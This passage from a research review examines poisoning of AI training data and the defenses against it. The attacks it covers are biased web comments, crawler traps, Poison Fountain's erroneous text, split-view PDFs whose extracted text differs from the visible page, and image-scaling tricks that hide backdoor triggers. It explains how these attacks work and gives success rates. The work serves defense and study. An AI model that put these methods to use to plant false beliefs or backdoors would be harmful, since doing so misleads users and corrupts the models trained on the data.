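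The comments were also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiments. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for each document that Souly and colleagues used. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments may be far too few. Matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 comments, and attempts on more than 6 million pages.

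Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, the attacker would have to try every page in the crawl. The attacker would then control only a short comment below somebody else's article in each affected document, rather than a whole Wikipedia page.

The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and companies that train large models may use different ones. It is still useful because it separates the chance of posting a comment from the chance that anyone will train on it. Even if every page in the crawl had comments, only about 4% of the attacker's attempts would succeed.

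Comments would also make repetition across many sites a weaker reason to trust a claim, because one person could post it on hundreds of unrelated websites without owning any of them.

Dolma 3 filters whole documents, and seems to remove these pages mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. The filters passed 7.2% of documents with their original comments and 5.5% of those with test comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as higher risk. A change in the comments is easier to interpret than a change in the whole page, although most new comments are harmless.

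Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters like those in a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2% of documents, while ordinary-looking claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting may therefore stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but it is much less useful against false statements in normal language.

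### Why advertisements did not work

Anyone can also put text on other people's websites by buying space through an advertising network, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements when they examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertising network fills these only when a visitor's browser runs a script, and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

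The researchers then fetched 10,000 of the pages with a browser that did run the scripts. Most of the slots now had advertisements, but 76% of the slots held them in separate frames whose contents did not become part of the page's text. About 6% contained text within the page itself. The researchers inspected this text and found automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray pieces of code, but nothing from an advertiser. An attacker could therefore have paid for a large advertising campaign without adding any text to the training data.

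### What poisoned comments did to trained models

To find out whether such comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 examples for each pair of companies, trained on 40 and kept the other 20 for testing.

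In the test, the researchers compared two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. They measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the one favouring the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

They then instruction-tuned the models, training them on examples of helpful answers so that they would behave like assistants. These examples contained no poison. The table shows the average results when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

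| Parameters | Clean model, before tuning | Poisoned model, before tuning | Clean model, after tuning | Poisoned model, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the poison raised the score by about 20 percentage points at every model size. Tuning reduced the effect to about 40% of its original size in the smallest model and to less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining one-to-three-point difference in the larger models could easily be noise.

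A poisoning rate of 0.001% still raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 11 points before tuning and by 2 points afterwards. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so this rate amounts to 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the estimated 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the dataset. The 190,000 pages needed for 250 documents are therefore a poor guide to how many this effect would require.

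*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned pretraining data could still affect AI agents with up to 4 billion parameters after later training on clean data, and that the effect grew with model size. Instruction tuning therefore cannot be assumed to make larger models safe in general. The two studies planted different behaviours with different kinds of text, which may explain why only one effect faded.

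### Tools that serve false text to crawlers

Some website owners already try to feed bad data to AI developers, often openly and on their own sites. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed the output of several such tools into public datasets. (This is a different team from the one that developed OTCCLIP.)

Two of the tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler traps. They serve crawlers generated pages that link to more generated pages, mainly to waste the crawlers' time and bandwidth. Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the same preceding words in a sample of real text. The phrases sound natural, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

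Zhang and colleagues tested how long such a trap could hold a crawler by running Iocaine on their own machine alongside an ordinary site with similar pages. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, each request produced an average of 4.37 new addresses, and when the researchers stopped after 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses remained unvisited.

The third tool, Poison Fountain, is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it, and it generates a new response each time. Three people checked a sample of 322 responses and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of them.

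Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl for pages from eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such content. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents:

- 495 from a Nepenthes site;
- 55 from a trap that a blogger had built;
- 14 from Poison Fountain.

The other five addresses had contributed nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, for instance, and another returned only "too many requests" errors. The three successful addresses all belonged to the tools' own developers, so there is little evidence that other people's installations have reached the archive. The main count of 564 excludes another 4,353 documents that the researchers found on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in their data had mentioned those sites.

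A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters before a model can learn from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched part of FineWeb, which contains filtered pages from crawls up to June 2025. They found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents from two crawls. One of its sentences, about the Red Sox and the Dutch, includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from the same site in those two crawls, so FineWeb's filters apparently removed nearly all of them.

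The filters for code did much worse. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing software, published the steps they used to clean their training data. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a reconstruction of those steps, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code that people had checked, 66.5% contained errors before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The filters check whether a file looks like proper source code, not whether the program does what it should.

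This test of the filters does not show that Poison Fountain's code has entered StarCoder2's training data. StarCoder2 was trained on files from public code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there. Three sets of text filters kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's ordinary text, and none removed any of it because of its errors.

Checking the content itself is difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured how well their judgments matched using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 among the human checkers, but only 0.16 to 0.57 between the models and the humans. For code, a developer could also run the program or check whether the functions it calls exist, though this would take a lot of computation for a large dataset.

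These findings are not evidence that the tools have harmed a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are far fewer than the 250 in the backdoor experiments, and their errors have no common trigger or target.

Crawler traps are even less likely to plant a particular belief, but enough nonsense could make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison. If ε is the share of poisoned text, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

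Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The researchers used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to measure a general loss of quality. One page among 443 million is a vastly smaller share, and any effect would almost certainly be too small to notice.

Developers who want to exclude this material can start by blocking the addresses that the tools' users have made public. Blocking can miss pages, because a website owner can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain without telling anyone, and the text will appear under the website's own address. A list of hashes would not help much with Poison Fountain either, because the service generates new text, with a different hash, for every request.

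## Files that people and models read differently

A matching hash shows that two people have the same file, but software has to process that file before a person or a model can use it. One program displays a PDF as pages, and another extracts its text for training. If the two programs produce different results, a reviewer can approve content that the model never receives, even though the file hasn't changed.

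Unlike when a website sends crawlers special pages, everyone here receives the same file, so *x*′ equals *x* in the notation used earlier. V(*x*) is what a person sees on opening the file, and P(*x*) is what the training software gets from it. A caption or quality score based on V(*x*) may be wrong about P(*x*).

### Two sets of instructions in a PDF

A PDF stores each character as a numeric code, and a font supplies the shape that a viewer draws for that code. A program that extracts text usually ignores the shapes. It looks up each code in a separate table, or uses replacement text that the file supplies for part of the page. The PDF standard allows both methods so that people can search a document, copy from it or listen to it with a screen reader.

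The PDF standard does not require the text a program extracts to match the shapes displayed on the page. A guide to dog breeds could therefore display "the husky is a dog" while a program extracts "the husky is a cat". Liu and Ming (2026) call such files "split-view PDFs" and describe 25 mismatches in four families in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*.

| Family | Mismatches | Cause | Example |
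|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares text that differs from the shapes on the page | The page shows "dog", but a program extracts "cat" |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white page | "Huskies are cats" appears only in the extracted text |
| Reading order | 3 | The file stores visible words in a different order from the one people read them in | A table pairs "husky" with "dog" and "Siamese" with "cat", but a program extracts "husky Siamese dog cat" |
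| Font decoding | 8 | Information about a font is missing or incomplete, and programs make up for it in different ways | The page shows "ABC", but a program extracts "CAB" |

Filters that look for hidden text can help with only one of these families, because in the other three all the words are visible but the program extracts them wrongly.

### Tests on working systems

To find the mismatches, Liu and Ming had a language model search a machine-readable version of the standard for places where programs might behave differently. They turned its suggestions into 532 groups of test files. In 72 of the groups, different programs extracted different text from the same file. Many of these cases had the same cause, which left 25 distinct mismatches. They found no close counterpart to 14 of these in earlier research.

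They then tried all 25 on 16 tools for processing PDFs. Adobe Acrobat did best, but the text it extracted still differed from the page in 9 cases. The text extracted by PDFium, which the Chromium browser uses, differed in 22.

Liu and Ming also sent documents to seven commercial AI services, using models available in March 2026, and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the model repeated the invisible version at least once in ten attempts. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. Of 169 successful attacks, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. When they removed the mismatches from the documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's version.

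The companies have since released newer models, but the results seemed to depend mainly on the software that converts the PDF. Three Anthropic models of different abilities were exposed to the same 15 mismatches. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure.

This study tested documents that people give to trained models. Liu and Ming did not train a model on split-view PDFs, and nobody else appears to have done so. The results are still relevant to training because developers use some of the same tools to prepare training text.

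### How training corpora get their text

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how the company built a training corpus, also called FinePDFs, from PDFs in Common Crawl. The corpus has about 3 trillion tokens, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using its Italian documents to train a language model.

Hugging Face extracted text from the files in two ways. For 918.5 million files, or 71% of the total, it took the embedded text with a tool called Docling. For the other 368.8 million, mostly scans and files that Common Crawl had stored incompletely, it used a vision-language model to transcribe images of the pages, a form of optical character recognition (OCR). The second method gave the best results in early checks, but Hugging Face could not afford to use it for every file.

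Split-view PDFs exploit the embedded-text method. In Liu and Ming's tests, Docling was exposed to 18 of the 25 mismatches when it worked from embedded text. Hugging Face used a modified version of Docling, so its exact number may differ.

Hugging Face chose Docling by running seven extraction tools on the same documents, training small models on the results, and comparing the models' test scores. It did not compare the extracted text with the visible pages. Comparing test scores is a sensible way to find useful text, but a few documents that call huskies cats would hardly affect the scores. Hugging Face also trained a classifier to rate extraction quality, but its only input is the extracted text. The classifier can detect garbled characters, but it can't check whether a clean sentence such as "the husky is a cat" matches the visible page.

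Hugging Face did go back to the page images to fix one problem. Its OCR model sometimes invented text for blank pages or pages of graphics, and the invented paragraphs always began with "The". The company had another model look at the pages whose text began this way and removed the invented text. The problem affected about 0.1% of pages.

The Allen Institute for AI relied much more on page images for its Olmo 3 language models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers collected 238 million PDFs and extracted the text with olmOCR, their own OCR system. After filtering, text from PDFs made up 13.6% of the main pretraining data. When olmOCR failed on a page, the developers used the PDF's embedded text, but they excluded any document where this happened on more than one page in 250.

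However, olmOCR gives its model some of the embedded text along with the image, because this greatly reduces invented passages (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, *olmOCR*, 2025). Hidden text could therefore still reach the model. Liu and Ming did not test olmOCR, so it is unclear whether the model would copy this text into its output.

The developers of olmOCR compared its output side by side with the visible pages, in batches of 20 to 50 documents. They also built a benchmark that checks whether the right phrases appear in the right order. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports that the first release scored 68.2% on this benchmark and its successor 82.4%. These checks measure ordinary extraction errors on selected pages. Nobody appears to have searched a whole training corpus for deliberate mismatches.

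It is also unclear how often an attacker would need a split-view PDF. Someone with their own website can publish false statements openly, since developers rarely have people read the pages they collect. A split-view PDF is more useful when a person has to approve the document first, such as a journal editor or a librarian who manages a university's archive. It could also mislead an investigator who opens a suspicious file and finds nothing wrong with it.

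### PDFs downloaded a second time

*FinePDFs* was also open to ordinary split-view poisoning. Until March 2025, Common Crawl stored only the first megabyte of each file, which cut off many PDFs. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of these again from their original addresses, some dating from 2013, and obtained 137 million PDFs. Anyone who had taken over one of the domains in the meantime could have supplied a different document.

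After Hugging Face removed exact duplicates, the files it had downloaded again made up about 10% of the total, but probably a much larger share of the text. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that Common Crawl had truncated 23% of them, which held 63% of the text. If the difference in length was similar in *FinePDFs*, the second download supplied nearly 40% of its text before further filtering.

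Hugging Face checked that each new file was a PDF and removed damaged ones. It could have made a stronger check, because Common Crawl still had the first megabyte of most of the originals. A new file that began with exactly the same data was probably the same document. Hugging Face could have set aside files that didn't match, although this would also have excluded some legitimate updates.

*CCpdf* (Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller collection, published as an index of PDFs with a download script. It is therefore an address-list dataset, and everyone who uses the script faces the same risk.

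### Pictures that change when they shrink

Image models usually need pictures of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures before training. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates how nearest-neighbour scaling, one common method, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. If a picture is 2,240 pixels wide and high, only one pixel in 100 remains. An attacker can change just the pixels that remain, so that a person sees a photograph of apples at full size but the model receives one of a husky.

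Let *S* be the photograph of apples and *T* the small picture of the husky. The attacker looks for a change Δ that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first part keeps the change to the large picture as small as possible. The second requires every pixel value in the shrunken picture to be within ε of the corresponding value in *T*.

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used this attack, which other researchers had already described, to hide poisoned training data. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 256 pixels across and hid a black square that appeared only when software shrank the pictures again. With 5% of the training pictures altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not make it less successful.

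That experiment also changed the labels, which a split-view attacker cannot do. But Quiring and Rieck tested a second attack that left the labels unchanged. They blended a faint picture of a dog, for example, into many pictures of cats, so that the model would learn to classify that dog as a cat. The scaling trick hid the dog from anyone who looked at the full-size pictures. Someone who controlled enough web addresses with captions about cats could try the same attack.

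Existing detection methods shrank a picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. Quiring and Rieck found that two of these methods missed the black square because it took up so little of the picture. The methods did better when the hidden change covered the whole picture, until the researchers adjusted the attack to keep the overall pattern of brightness similar.

The attacker has to know which scaling method the developer uses and the image size the model takes. Quiring and Rieck thought an insider could plausibly know this. An outsider who poisons a public dataset would have to guess, and different users may prepare the same images differently, although popular software and standard sizes make guessing easier.

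According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attack is possible because common scaling methods do not give all pixels equal weight. The paper describes a simple defense, area scaling, which gives them equal weight by averaging all the pixels in each part of the picture. In the example above, each pixel in the small picture would be the average of 100 pixels in the large one. To turn the apples into a husky, the attacker would have to change those averages, which would make the husky visible at full size too.

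Area scaling is available in several standard image libraries, so developers have little reason not to use it. However, it does not reveal tampering or protect against a trigger that is visible at full size.

### Checking what the model receives

PDFs are harder to protect. A developer can ignore the embedded text and extract everything from images of the pages, which show what a person would see. Liu and Ming found that this works well if done consistently. Google's Gemini web chat seemed to use page images for short documents, and none of the 25 mismatches worked against it in documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages it apparently switched to embedded text without any notice to the user, and 21 of the 25 worked.

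Cost is a likely reason for such a switch. Poznanski and colleagues put the price of running olmOCR at about $190 per million pages. Documents in *CCpdf* averaged about 13 pages. If the 918.5 million files that Hugging Face sent to Docling were similar in length, processing them with olmOCR would have cost about $2.3 million. That is easily affordable for a large AI company but not for many research groups. OCR also introduces errors, such as the invented paragraphs in *FinePDFs*.

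A developer could instead extract the text both ways and compare the results. Liu and Ming suggest that the extracted text should include everything important on the page and make no important claim that is missing from the page or contradicts it. Comparing only the characters would raise many false alarms, because OCR makes spelling mistakes and people can reasonably read some layouts in more than one order. To compare meanings, the developer would need another model, which could also make mistakes.

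Liu and Ming therefore built a faster scanner that looks for suspicious structures inside the PDF. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for drawing the pages and running OCR. The table shows how many ordinary documents the scanner flagged.

| Family | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
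| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

A flagged document may be harmless. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font-decoding cases, and all were harmless, mostly papers made with the typesetting system TeX. At the rate for web PDFs, semantic overrides alone would lead the scanner to flag about 4 million of the files that Hugging Face sent to Docling. Running OCR on 4 million files takes much less computation than running it on 918.5 million. But Liu and Ming wrote the scanner's rules for the 25 mismatches they already knew about, so an attacker might find another that it misses.

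Developers can also make sure that every annotation describes P(*x*) by extracting the text or shrinking the picture first, saving the result, and having people or programs label and score the saved version. *FinePDFs* partly works this way, because Hugging Face distributes the extracted text and calculates its quality scores from it. Hugging Face also records which extraction method it used for each document, although it corrected some of these labels in November 2025.

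This would have exposed the black square to anyone who looked at the shrunken pictures. It helps less with false text. A reviewer can see that "the husky is a cat" is wrong, but a false claim about an obscure chemical would look like any other sentence. The reviewer would have to compare it with the page to see that someone had tampered with it.

Annotations made this way apply only to one version of the processed data, so a developer who switches to larger images or a better extraction tool has to repeat the checks. Maintainers of datasets distributed as lists of web addresses have a further problem, because each user processes the images separately. The maintainers could publish hashes of the shrunken images and specify which software to use, but a small difference between software versions could make an image that no one has tampered with fail the check.
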